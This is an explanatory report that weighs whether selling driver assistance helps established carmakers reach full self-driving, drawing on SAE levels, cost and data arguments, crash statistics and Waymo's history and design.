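# Does selling driver assistance give established carmakers an advantage in reaching full self-driving?

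## Driver assistance, full autonomy and the two routes between them

Driver assistance features steer, brake or accelerate a car while a human driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. Nearly every large carmaker sells them. A fully self-driving car drives without anyone inside ready to take over. Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, already work this way in parts of several American and Chinese cities.

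Many people in the car industry believe that driver assistance will grow into full self-driving. They expect a firm that already sells millions of cars to improve its features year by year until the driver has nothing left to do, and to get there more cheaply, and with more cars on the road, than a newcomer that builds a driverless car from scratch. This view combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The engineering claim is that improving driver assistance leads to a car that needs no driver. The business claim is that the established carmakers are the ones who gain if it does.

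### What the features do, and what they leave to the driver

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Basic lane-keeping nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line, and a fuller form called lane centring steers continuously. Mercedes-Benz pioneered adaptive cruise control in 1999 and Nissan introduced lane-keeping in 2001, according to *Automakers and Silicon Valley have competing visions for self-driving cars* (The Christian Science Monitor, July 2015). Hands-free driving combines lane centring with speed control, so the driver can let go of the wheel but must still watch the road.

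That is still only part of driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for the field, defines the task as also including noticing what happens around the car, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. Driver assistance covers only a little of this. It cannot recognise some events at all and relies on the driver to catch them.

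A driverless system has no such person, so it must handle whatever it meets within its operating limits (the roads, speeds, weather and places in which its makers intend it to work, known as its "operational design domain"). That includes road crews and police officers directing traffic by hand. Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project, told an audience at Volpe, the US transport department's research centre, that the car must also predict where everyone is about to go. The system must not start outside its limits, and it must detect when it is about to leave them. When something breaks, it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. On a motorway, it may first have to steer out of the moving lanes, using backup power if the main supply has failed. A system that can drive may still be unable to stop safely after a failure, and SAE International treats the two as separate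 functions.

Operating limits can shrink as well as grow. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways after its cars entered closed lanes and construction zones. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all 15 of its American markets but continued to drive on city streets.

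### The SAE levels on one commute

SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and brief emergency interventions at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance: steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Driver assistance: steering and speed together, including hands-free driving | Driver | Driver |
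| 3 | Eyes-off driving under set conditions | System | System, until it asks the person to take over |
| 4 | Driverless operation within operating limits | System | System |
| 5 | Driverless operation wherever a typically skilled person could drive | System | System |

"Responsible" here means having the job of driving. The law determines who pays after a crash, and SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the feature to do. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver at the wheel therefore counts as Level 4, while a system in a private car that handles a whole trip under its owner's supervision counts as Level 2, even if the two drive equally well.

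One car can operate at several levels in a single journey, so the levels are not successive steps, or at least not equal ones. Suppose a commuter owns a very well-equipped car. She drives out of her street herself, at Level 0, and switches on adaptive cruise control on the main road, which is Level 1. On the motorway the car steers too, and she takes her hands off the wheel (Level 2). When traffic slows to a crawl, she lets the car take over entirely and answers her email (Level 3). When the jam clears, the car alerts her to take over again. She leaves the motorway and drives through the town centre with no help at all, past cyclists, buses and a junction where the lights have failed. At the office she gets out and the car parks itself, at Level 4.

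All of these features are among SAE International's examples, and one car could offer them all. Yet her car reached its highest level in the easiest place, and she drove the hardest stretch without assistance. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 hardly changed her job, but Level 3 relieved her of watching the road, which requires far more of the system. Where a car drives matters as much as its level. Evans (2018) made this point in *Steps to autonomous cars*, noting that the same car might reach Level 4 in one neighbourhood and only Level 2 in another. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, yet SAE International says that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather is technically much harder. It also states that the levels are not ranked by sophistication or order of arrival. Templeton (2016), in *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be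 meaningful*, objected that people will read the numbers as a progression despite such disclaimers. He thought many Level 2 designs had no path to the reliability that a car needs to drive empty.

This also matters commercially. Even with her car's driver-assistance features, the commuter had to be in the car, licensed and sober. Only a system that completes whole trips can carry a blind passenger alone or drive empty to the next customer.

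Her return to the wheel when the jam cleared is an example of the handover problem, the difficulty of getting an inattentive person to take back control in time. At Level 3, the person may look away but must respond when the car signals, and under the standard the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The problem looks milder at Level 2 because the driver is supposed to watch throughout, but drivers stop watching as the system improves. SAE International still assigns the job of taking over to someone who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car, but this doesn't show that anyone can do it. *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2015), a report from the International Transport Forum, the intergovernmental transport body at the OECD, listed handover among the problems not yet satisfactorily solved.

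### Two kinds of firm, two routes

An established carmaker is a firm that already sold cars in volume in 2009, when Google began its self-driving project. Any other firm developing the technology is a newcomer. Some newcomers make cars, including Tesla, which had launched its first model, the Roadster, only in 2008 and in small numbers, and Xpeng of China, which did not yet exist in 2009. Others, such as Waymo and the Chinese search company Baidu, do not make cars. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of cameras and driving software, dates from 1999 but counts as a newcomer because it has never sold a car.

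On the staged route, a firm sells driver assistance and improves it to handle more tasks until the car needs no driver. On the direct route, a firm builds a driverless system from the start for a small area, then adds more places. The International Transport Forum pointed out that both routes are gradual, and that traditional carmakers generally favoured the staged route and new entrants the direct one. If that were still true, nobody could tell whether a firm succeeded because of its route or because of the kind of firm it was, but there are now traditional carmakers and new entrants on both routes.

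| | Staged route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| **Established carmaker** | Mercedes-Benz, Audi, BMW and Honda; General Motors (Super Cruise); Ford (BlueCruise); Toyota; BYD | General Motors (Cruise); Ford (Argo AI); Hyundai (Motional) |
| **Newcomer** | Tesla; Xpeng; Mobileye, Nvidia and Wayve as suppliers | Waymo; Baidu; Pony.ai |

Super Cruise and BlueCruise are hands-free systems for private cars. Cruise, Argo AI and Motional are robotaxi developers that the carmakers listed beside them bought or backed. Some placements are approximate. Mobileye, the chipmaker Nvidia and the London start-up Wayve sell to established carmakers, so those carmakers share in any progress the suppliers make. Toyota and Hyundai have their own driver assistance and also supply vehicles to newcomers on the direct route.

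Tesla and Cruise show why whether the staged route works is a separate question from whether it favors established carmakers. If Tesla reaches driverless operation by improving the driver assistance it sells, the staged route works, but no established carmaker has gained from it. If Cruise failed, the cause might be the direct route or General Motors' ownership, and neither explanation would clarify the prospects of Super Cruise, General Motors' driver assistance system.

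### The two camps around 2015

Richard Candler, a product strategist at Nissan Europe, gave the most definite statement of the carmakers' position in *Industry Shifting to Driverless Cars at Different Speeds* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2015). He said Nissan would begin in 2016 with a system that drove within a single lane, then add lane changes and overtaking, and then city junctions, with "full Autonomous Drive systems" available by 2020. All of it would build on safety technology that hundreds of thousands of Nissan drivers already used. But Candler also said that customers wanted to stay at the centre of the driving, and that Nissan aimed to support the driver "rather than taking over altogether". That aim is hard to reconcile with a plan to make the driver unnecessary, and by the end of 2020 Nissan was not selling a car that could drive without one. Other carmakers allowed more time. The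 Christian Science Monitor put the industry's target at perhaps 2025, whereas Google promised a self-driving car within five years.

Google thought the staged route would not lead to full self-driving. In his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson compared it to hoping that someone who works hard enough at jumping will one day fly. He also contrasted how often the two kinds of system have to be right. A driver-assistance system has to act when the driver makes a dangerous mistake, which by his figures happens about once in 100,000 miles. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, so it has to be right about a hundred million times over the same distance.

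The figure overstates the gap, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same decision, and most wrong ones would hurt nobody. Urmson's example of a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road is more persuasive. Driver assistance cannot brake on a suspicion, because drivers wouldn't tolerate a car that kept stopping for no reason, while a self-driving car can slow down and take a better look. But he was describing the driver assistance of his day, chiefly automatic braking. A supervised system that drives from door to door makes the same stream of decisions and can slow for the same pedestrian. Walford reports that Mercedes-Benz is starting to offer such a point-to-point system in some Californian cities in December 2026.

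Urmson's argument about drivers has held up better than the rest of his case. Google employees stopped paying attention in a trial of a supervised prototype, and Urmson concluded that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves. If so, every improvement on the staged route makes the handover problem worse until the car no longer needs a driver. When the host named Tesla as a company on that route and suggested it would end badly, Urmson agreed, though he said driver assistance could save many lives in the meantime. Alexander Hars, a German consultant, made a similar point to Inside Unmanned Systems, saying that people cannot stay alert for hours while a car drives itself.

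David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety argued for caution, warning in The Christian Science Monitor that a technology that arrived too early and failed could set the whole field back. The camps did not stay separate for long. In March 2016 General Motors bought Cruise, then a firm of 40 people. *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?* (Griffith, 2016) put the price at $1 billion.

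### What it would mean to outcompete

The clearest measure of success is how far a firm's cars travel, and how many passengers they carry, with no human inside to step in. This excludes supervised miles, which a system drives while a person watches and can correct it, because they reflect the joint performance of the system and the person. Fleet size is a rough substitute. Pony.ai, a Chinese newcomer, reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, according to Walford. Hyundai's Motional, by contrast, did not open its driverless service in Las Vegas until 2 December.

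Established carmakers look much stronger if one counts cars sold with a given feature, but the count needs to name the feature, because a car with hands-free driving still needs a driver. Most privately owned cars may continue to need one for some time. Walford cites a new actuarial study that projects only a small share of highly automated vehicles among privately owned cars over the next decade.

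How much a carmaker profits from self-driving depends on which part of the industry has market power. Evans, in *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars*, looked for that power in the driving software, the routing of cars across a city and robotaxi fleets, more than in the cars themselves. On that view, a carmaker could build most of the world's self-driving cars and earn roughly the same on them as on any other car. Valuations are a poor measure of profit because they reflect what investors expect of a company, as with the valuation of about $140 billion that investors were discussing for Waymo in late 2026.

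A firm can also succeed by continuing to develop its own driving system after others have shut theirs down or started buying one. Egil Juliussen, an analyst at the consulting firm IHS Automotive, suggested to The Christian Science Monitor in 2015 that carmakers might abandon their own systems for a technology company's software. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Maserati, has since demonstrated prototypes from both brands that use Wayve's technology to drive hands-free from door to door, under supervision, as Walford reports. If those cars reach the market and sell, Stellantis will have succeeded in the number of cars sold, and perhaps in profit, while using a newcomer's driving system.

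## The argument for the established carmakers, step by step

Nissan's 2015 plan to go from single-lane driving to full autonomy within about four years depended on many things besides engineering. The argument for the established carmakers has seven premises, and different evidence would count against each.

| | Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales of driver assistance pay for its development | Few owners pay, or their money covers only a small part of the cost |
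| 2 | Large volumes bring down the cost of sensors and chips | Newcomers buy the same parts at similar prices |
| 3 | Customers' cars supply driving data | A firm with a small fleet reaches driverless operation first, or suppliers end up with the data |
| 4 | Newcomers cannot easily copy factories, dealers and service networks | Newcomers buy the vehicles they need and do without dealers |
| 5 | Experience with regulators and liability counts | Newcomers win permission for driverless cars as early as carmakers do, and keep it |
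| 6 | Drivers come to trust automation gradually | People who have never used driver assistance ride in robotaxis readily, or trust turns into inattention |
| 7 | Engineers can develop the assistance system into a driverless one | Drivers still have to rescue the system too often after years of improvement, or driverless operation needs a new design |

If the last premise is false, driver assistance may still be a good business because of the other six, but it won't lead to full self-driving. The money, the cheap parts and the data all come from selling cars in volume, which a newcomer such as Tesla can do too. Only the existing factories, the dealers and the decades of dealing with regulators are specific to established carmakers.

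### Who pays for development

Suppose developing a self-driving system costs $1 billion a year on either route. This figure and the inputs marked "assumed" below are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any company.

| | Carmaker selling driver assistance | Robotaxi operator |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost per year (assumed) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Vehicles (assumed) | 1 million | 4,000 |
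| Development cost per vehicle | $1,000 | $250,000 |
| What customers pay (assumed) | $300 a year, from 30% of owners | $20 a ride, for 500,000 rides a week |
| Revenue per year | $90 million | $520 million |

The carmaker spreads the development cost over far more cars, but its subscriptions recover only 9% of that cost, while the operator's fares equal 52%. However, the operator has to use its fares to buy, charge, clean and insure its cars. If that takes three-quarters of each fare (another assumption), $130 million remains for development, not far above the carmaker's $90 million.

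The two businesses differ more clearly in how they grow. Each equipped car on the road brings the carmaker an average of $90 a year, so it needs about 11 million of them to cover the $1 billion. At 1 million sales a year, that takes 11 years if nobody scraps a car or cancels. The operator keeps $32,500 a year from each robotaxi, so it needs about 31,000. A large carmaker can plausibly sell 11 million cars, but the operator can reach its target only if its cars already drive without a human driver. The premise about money is therefore strongest in the years before driverless operation works, when driver assistance brings in some income and a robotaxi developer depends on investors' money.

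The carmaker's calculation also leaves out the cost of the sensors and the computer. *How to Promote Autonomous Driving with Evolving Technology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a manufacturer that can either fit this hardware to every car or charge for it separately. Fitting it to every car lets owners subscribe later, but the manufacturer also pays for the hardware of those who never do. At an assumed $500 a car, the carmaker would spend $500 million on 1 million cars, or about $1,670 per subscriber. Recovering that would take more than five years of subscriptions.

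Li and colleagues found that manufacturers selling subscriptions usually do better to charge for the hardware separately, because subscribers can cancel. But then fewer cars carry the sensors, and the carmaker loses some of the volume and data that were supposed to be its advantage. In their model, a one-off licence is also better for the manufacturer than a subscription when the technology is improving fast, because customers would otherwise wait for the better version before subscribing. The carmaker then gets its money early but still owes those customers the improvements.

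Buying parts in volume does lower their price. In 2017 Evans expected lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to fall from about $50,000 to a few hundred dollars and become a commodity that anyone could buy. A carmaker's large orders would therefore make lidar cheaper for its rivals as well. In his 2018 essay *Is Tesla disruptive?*, Evans noted that a full set of such sensors then added tens of thousands of dollars to a car. A developer could pay this for a few hundred test vehicles, but no carmaker could add that much to the price of a family car. Firms on the direct route could therefore work with better sensors years before firms on the staged route could afford to sell them.

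### How much driving data is enough

A network effect exists when a product gets better for each user as more people use it. Evans found such effects in two kinds of self-driving data: maps and records of how people behave on the road. Many self-driving cars compare their sensor readings with a detailed three-dimensional map of the road, and every car that passes can also correct the map. A firm with 500,000 such cars would keep its maps more up to date than a firm with 10,000. Software learns from the records of behavior to predict what a driver or cyclist will do next. Engineers can also turn recorded situations into simulations and test each new version of the software on them.

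A large fleet helps most with rare events. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, counted 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024 over about 3.29 trillion miles, or one for every 91 million miles (*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, 2026). Suppose a carmaker's customers have 1 million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year, and a robotaxi company has 4,000 cars that each cover 50,000. At the national rate, the customers' cars would drive enough miles for about 110 fatal crashes a year, and the robotaxis enough for about two. The carmaker therefore has many more chances to record the situations that kill people, if its cars have cameras to capture them and a connection to send the recordings back.

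Whether this is decisive depends on how soon extra data stops helping. Evans thought it had to stop at some point, because a car that could drive in Naples for a year without getting confused would have little left to improve. Writing again in 2018, he did not know whether reaching that point would take data from a thousand cars or a million, and he said better machine learning might reduce the amount needed. If a thousand cars are enough, many firms can collect the data and a fleet of millions gives no lasting lead. Smaller carmakers could also pool their maps.

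A carmaker has to keep its data to profit from it, which is difficult if it buys the driving system from a supplier. The supplier needs the data to improve the system, which it then sells to the carmaker's competitors. Evans compared carmakers in this position to the PC makers whose sales strengthened Microsoft while their own machines became near-commodities. He thought most carmakers wanted to build their own systems because they feared the same outcome.

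Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2023), in *Revisiting Disruption*, considered the carmakers' position stronger. Carmakers have the easiest access to the networks inside their vehicles and can decide who else gets access. Some pass records to intermediaries, which combine data from several makers for uses that include training self-driving software. But Jacobides and colleagues found that carmakers hold back much of their data, which makes the pooled data less valuable. Logs of speed and braking also don't show what the driver was reacting to, such as a child running out from behind a van.

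### Factories and dealers

Inventors often lose the profits from an invention to firms that copy it. Teece gives the example of the British company EMI in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper. EMI introduced its CAT scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. To profit from an invention, a firm also needs complementary assets such as factories, marketing and after-sales service, and its competitors may have better ones.

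Teece sorted these assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. Generic assets don't need to be tailored to it. For example, most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory can make other things. An asset is specialised if only one of the two depends on the other, and cospecialised if each depends on the other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped to service it. A firm can usually rent generic assets. Relying on another firm for specialised or cospecialised assets is riskier, because one or both parties must invest in something that loses its value if they stop working together.

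The owner of complementary assets, such as factories, does best when the invention is easy to copy and the industry has settled on a basic design, so that firms compete on price. If patents or secrecy protect the invention, the inventor has time to acquire those assets itself. The carmakers' factories would therefore be most valuable if half a dozen suppliers sold driving systems much as they sell anti-lock brakes today, which is one of the futures Evans described. If only one or two firms can make a car drive itself, those firms can choose among the carmakers. Teece also argued that complementary assets matter little before a design has settled, because volumes are low. Self-driving may still be at that stage, since developers disagree about basics such as whether the car needs lidar.

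Car factories are hard to replace. Jacobides and colleagues found in 2023 that no contract manufacturer of electric cars had emerged, so a software company could not order cars to its own design the way Apple orders phones. They counted Tesla as the first firm since Hyundai and Kia to become a global carmaker. But a robotaxi developer may not need to become one. Waymo bought finished cars from Jaguar and Chrysler and fitted its equipment in a small factory in Michigan, according to the same paper. If several carmakers are willing to sell cars this way, owning factories doesn't protect established carmakers from newcomers.

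Dealers are a more doubtful asset. A robotaxi operator doesn't need showrooms. Evans pointed out that even for private cars, dealers' contracts often controlled who could install new software, which ruled out remote updates. A firm on the staged route needs to update the cars it has already sold, so the dealers who help sell its driver assistance can also make that system harder to improve.

### Regulators and customers

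Jacobides and colleagues expected the carmakers' long experience of safety rules and lawsuits to help them with autonomy. Carmakers bear liability for the whole vehicle and their suppliers generally do not, so a technology company that fears lawsuits might prefer to sell software and leave the carmaker in charge. They concede that start-ups can learn to deal with regulators, though it takes time.

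However, carmakers have rarely been held responsible for the driving itself, so their legal experience is more with faulty parts than with bad driving decisions. Regulators also let Waymo run driverless cars even though it had never made a car for sale, although California's freeway ban shows that a newcomer can lose permission too.

Gradual trust matters most for cars that people buy. In the model by Li and colleagues, some customers at first think self-driving doesn't suit the way they use a car, but may change their minds as they learn more. Others wait until it is reliable enough. These assumptions are reasonable, and driver assistance would give hesitant owners a way to learn. Evans imagined that drivers would use the manual controls less and less until carmakers hid them and finally took them out.

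Robotaxi passengers have much less at stake, because they can try one ride and go back to ordinary taxis if they dislike it. An operator may therefore not need years of driver assistance to prepare them. People can also come to trust a system too soon, as the Google employees did when they stopped watching the road.

### Would driverless cars disrupt the carmakers?

The best-known theory of how small firms beat large ones favours the carmakers, at least for driver assistance. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) distinguished sustaining innovations, which make a good product better for a firm's existing customers, from disruptive ones. Disruptive innovations start with people whom the established firms neglect, either at the cheap end of the market or outside it, and improve until mainstream customers switch.

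Established firms usually win contests over sustaining innovations because they fight to keep their best customers. In Christensen's study of the disk-drive industry, only 6% of the newcomers that entered such contests succeeded. Driver assistance is clearly a sustaining innovation, since it makes a new car more attractive to people who already buy new cars.

Robotaxis are harder to classify. Christensen and colleagues argued that Uber had not disrupted the taxi business, because it offered a better service to people who already took taxis. A robotaxi company that does the same would not count as disruptive either. But they also argued that the iPhone, a sustaining innovation among phones, went on to disrupt the laptop as the main way of getting online. A robotaxi might likewise begin as a better taxi and end up replacing the family car. Evans guessed that autonomy would cut the cost of an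 on-demand ride by at least three-quarters, enough to make many people reconsider owning a car.

Part of the theory, however, fits the car industry poorly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* divides it into four elements, one of which is that established firms overshoot what their customers need. Driver assistance has probably not done so, because the driver still has to watch the road.

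Christensen and colleagues advise established firms facing disruption to keep improving their main product but pursue the new opportunity in a separate division, because managers in the core business tend to underfund it. General Motors roughly did this when it owned Cruise and sold Super Cruise at the same time. The staged route conflicts with this advice because it has no separate division, and the people who improve lane centring are expected to go on to build the driverless car.

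Jacobides and colleagues thought people had exaggerated the danger of disruption in general. They started from the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who first argued that new firms displace old ones and later that large firms absorb innovation and survive. They proposed a pattern in between, "Mark III", in which established firms buy start-ups, ally with suppliers and invest in newcomers. They expected some carmakers and some start-ups to survive the current changes and many of both to fail.

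Most of the paper's evidence concerns electric cars. Designing one means reworking almost everything around the battery, including the heating and the weight. Carmakers have a century of practice at fitting a car's systems together, but autonomy requires different skills. Two of the paper's examples of Mark III, General Motors' purchase of Cruise and Ford's investment in Argo AI, left neither carmaker with a robotaxi business.

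### A change of architecture

The missing skill is software, according to Jacobides and colleagues. Carmakers have traditionally developed software one function at a time, whereas the new electric-car firms start with an operating system and build the car around it. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that 150 different companies had written the control software in Ford's cars and that Ford could not understand all of it. Volkswagen set up a separate software company, Cariad, and replaced both its own chief executive and Cariad's after difficulties with the software.

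*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers an explanation of why problems like this are hard to fix. It distinguishes what a firm knows about a product's parts from what it knows about how those parts work together.

| | The parts keep their basic concepts | The parts get new basic concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The links between parts stay the same** | Incremental innovation | Modular innovation |
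| **The links between parts change** | Architectural innovation | Radical innovation |

Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning is a radical one. A small portable fan is an architectural innovation. It has a motor, a blade and a control like the ceiling fan, but these parts interact differently, so the company may make mistakes if it follows its old design habits.

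Architectural innovations, which change how a product's parts fit together, can do surprising damage to established firms. Xerox had invented the core technologies of copiers, but when competitors brought out small, reliable ones in the 1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in the meantime. RCA built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the 1950s but saw little reason to pursue it, and Sony entered the American market with such radios using technology licensed from RCA. Henderson and Clark argued that once an industry agrees on a design, firms stop thinking about how the parts should fit together. The existing arrangement becomes embedded in their routines and in which engineers talk to each other, so nobody notices when it no longer works.

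Their paper predates self-driving, but it fits the move from driver assistance to a driverless car rather well. Evans described how the anti-lock brakes in a typical car were separate from the blind-spot detection. Different teams bought them from different suppliers, and the two systems were connected only at the dashboard. This works as long as a driver makes sense of it all. Without a driver, one system has to make the decisions and coordinate the cameras, radar, steering and brakes, and it must still be able to stop the car when one of them fails. Many of the parts are familiar, but the links between them are new. Software that learns to drive from data is also a new kind of part, so the change is probably between architectural and radical.

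This counts against established carmakers more than against the staged route. A newcomer that has designed its car around a central computer can improve its driver assistance without first untangling 150 suppliers' code. An established carmaker can buy a complete system, but then it may lose the data and some of the profit. Being good at software by the car industry's standards is not enough either. Evans pointed out that Tesla's rivals in autonomy were other software companies, so it would have to do better than Silicon Valley as well as Detroit.

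Cars already on the road are a further obstacle. In the model by Li and colleagues, owners cannot add the hardware after buying the car. If driverless operation turns out to need an extra sensor or backup steering, a software update cannot supply it. The carmaker would keep its income and its data, but the millions of cars it had sold would never become driverless.

### The reliability gap

If a driver-assistance system needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 miles, an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would take over ten times. That owner might reasonably think the car was almost ready to drive itself.

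Americans had 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion miles in 2024, according to NHTSA, or about one every 533,000 miles. If every rescue prevented a crash, the system would have to become 533 times as reliable to match human drivers.

That figure needs adjusting, mostly downwards. Many crashes are never reported to the police. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, used an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles that included unreported ones. That is one crash every 262,000 miles, which halves the gap. Many rescues also prevent only a missed turning or an annoyed driver behind. If only one in ten prevents a crash, the gap against police-reported crashes falls to about 53-fold. A driverless car can also sometimes avoid danger by stopping, which causes only a delay. Evans suggested that a weaker system might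 pull over more often and ask a remote operator for help, though this is more practical on a quiet street than in the fast lane of a motorway.

Improvement on this scale takes time unless the technology advances suddenly. Li and colleagues compiled figures from California's testing programme, in which test cars had 8,216 disengagements (occasions when a person had to take over) in 5.1 million kilometres in 2022. In 2023 they had 6,562 in 5.7 million kilometres, or about one every 540 miles, which lowered the rate by roughly 29%. At that pace, a system that now needs a person to take over every 1,000 miles would take about 18 years to become 533 times better. If the rate halved every year, it would take nine. The Californian figures combine many firms at very different stages, so they are weak evidence of how fast the best one can improve. But they do show why a system can get noticeably better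 every year and still be far from driverless.

### 275 million miles without a death

Even a system that has closed the gap has to be shown to be safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone before their record proved them at least as safe as human drivers. Americans died on the roads in 2013 at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treat this as the chance, F, of a death in any single mile:

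F = 1.09 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109

The chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of completing n miles in a row is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − F)ⁿ. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers might complete a long distance without a death by luck. To be 95% confident that luck is not the explanation, one needs a distance over which such a fleet would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

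(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. The requirement has hardly changed since, and is 272 million miles at the rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles.

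Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, because 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required for evidence about deaths. A commercial fleet of the 4,000 robotaxis assumed earlier, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in less than 17 months. Injuries are so much more common than deaths that about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same claim about injuries. A newcomer can therefore gather this evidence without millions of cars, but it has to carry passengers before the evidence about deaths is complete.

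The blog Driverless Future objected in 2016 that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and put the required distance at 67 million miles at 50% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates of 5 billion to 30 billion miles from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not use that approximation, but it assumes a car that can drive everywhere, as Kalra and Paddock acknowledged. A system restricted to motorways therefore needs to be compared with human drivers on motorways.

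If the system drove a tenth of the miles covered by 1 million customers' cars, it would accumulate 1 billion supervised miles a year and reach the test's 275 million in about 100 days. But the test concerns how often the system would kill someone if left alone, and these cars have a driver who can step in. At one rescue every 1,000 miles, drivers would step in 275,000 times over that distance. The system would be roughly level with human drivers if three of those rescues prevented a death, but its death rate would be about ten times as high if thirty did.

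Developers can replay a rescue to work out what the car would have done by itself, but there are so many rescues that misjudging one in 10,000 would mean 27 mistakes, far more than the three deaths at issue. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and may leave it off where driving is hardest. When someone dies, it can be unclear whether the system was at fault or the driver had stopped paying attention. Each software update changes the system, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

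Supervised miles are still useful for finding faults, and they can give engineers some confidence before they remove the driver. In December 2025, a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that engineers always know more about a car than its mileage when they put it on the road. His group asks how much a record of safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from the car's design and precautions. On that approach, a carmaker with billions of supervised miles might need fewer driverless ones. It would still have to remove the driver and start counting driverless miles from zero, probably in a small area at first, as firms on the direct route do.

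## Waymo: a newcomer that gave up driver assistance

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars in 15 American cities and sells no driver assistance. In 2012, when it was still Google's self-driving car project, it lent ordinary employees a motorway driving system, which they had to supervise, for their commutes. Because of how they behaved at the wheel, the company gave up driver assistance as a step towards full self-driving before it had sold anything.

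### The 2012 commuter trial

By the autumn of 2012 the engineers thought their software was good enough for people outside the team to try. They gave Lexus cars to Google employees who volunteered to use them for the freeway part of their commute. Each volunteer drove to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into a single lane and switched the system on. The engineers warned them that the technology was early and that they had to pay attention 100% of the time, ready to take over at any moment. The volunteers signed forms promising to do this, and they knew cameras were filming them.

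They liked the system, and all of them found the commute less stressful and tiring. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family afterwards. A man who loved driving his sports car had scoffed at the idea, but he too enjoyed handing over the dull part of driving. Over the following weeks, however, the cameras recorded people neglecting the road. One man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

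According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a post that predates the name Waymo, the team considered features that would keep drivers alert. But it knew of experiments in which some people took as long as 17 seconds to regain control, and it decided instead to build cars that could complete a whole trip without human intervention. The post says the team also wanted to help people who cannot drive.

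John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave a different account at the Frankfurt motor show in 2019. Matousek reports in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* that Krafcik called the system "AutoPilot", dated the episode to 2013, and said Google ended the project after an employee fell asleep in a car going about 55 miles an hour. The two accounts could both be true, since a trial that began in late 2012 may well have run into 2013, and more than one person may have misbehaved. Still, it is odd that the 2015 post leaves out the sleeping driver, who would have been a stronger example for its argument than the man with the laptop.

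Both accounts come from the company, which was explaining a choice it had already made. Neither gives the number of volunteers or how often their attention lapsed. The trial is good evidence that people who have promised to watch the road can stop doing so within weeks, but it doesn't show how common this is. Neither account describes an alarm that sounded when a driver looked away, which carmakers' hands-free systems now have.

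Krafcik's system had cameras, radar, lidar and a large onboard computer, and he blamed its quality for the drivers' complacency. Google had no cars to sell, so it could drop the system without losing sales. A carmaker that reached the same conclusion would have to withdraw a feature that its competitors still offered.

### How the direct route works

Waymo maps an area in detail before it carries passengers there. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a kind of memory that the software uses alongside the car's sensors. Because the car already has the permanent layout of a junction, its computer can focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map also gives engineers a head start in checking that the system is ready for a new place.

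The car has three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Their strengths overlap enough that one can partly substitute for another.

A few large machine-learning models turn this information into a planned path. A separate system in the car then checks every path and blocks any that is physically impossible, breaks traffic rules or risks a collision. Waymo also uses an image-and-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. That model is too slow to control the car, so it only supplies hints to the faster software.

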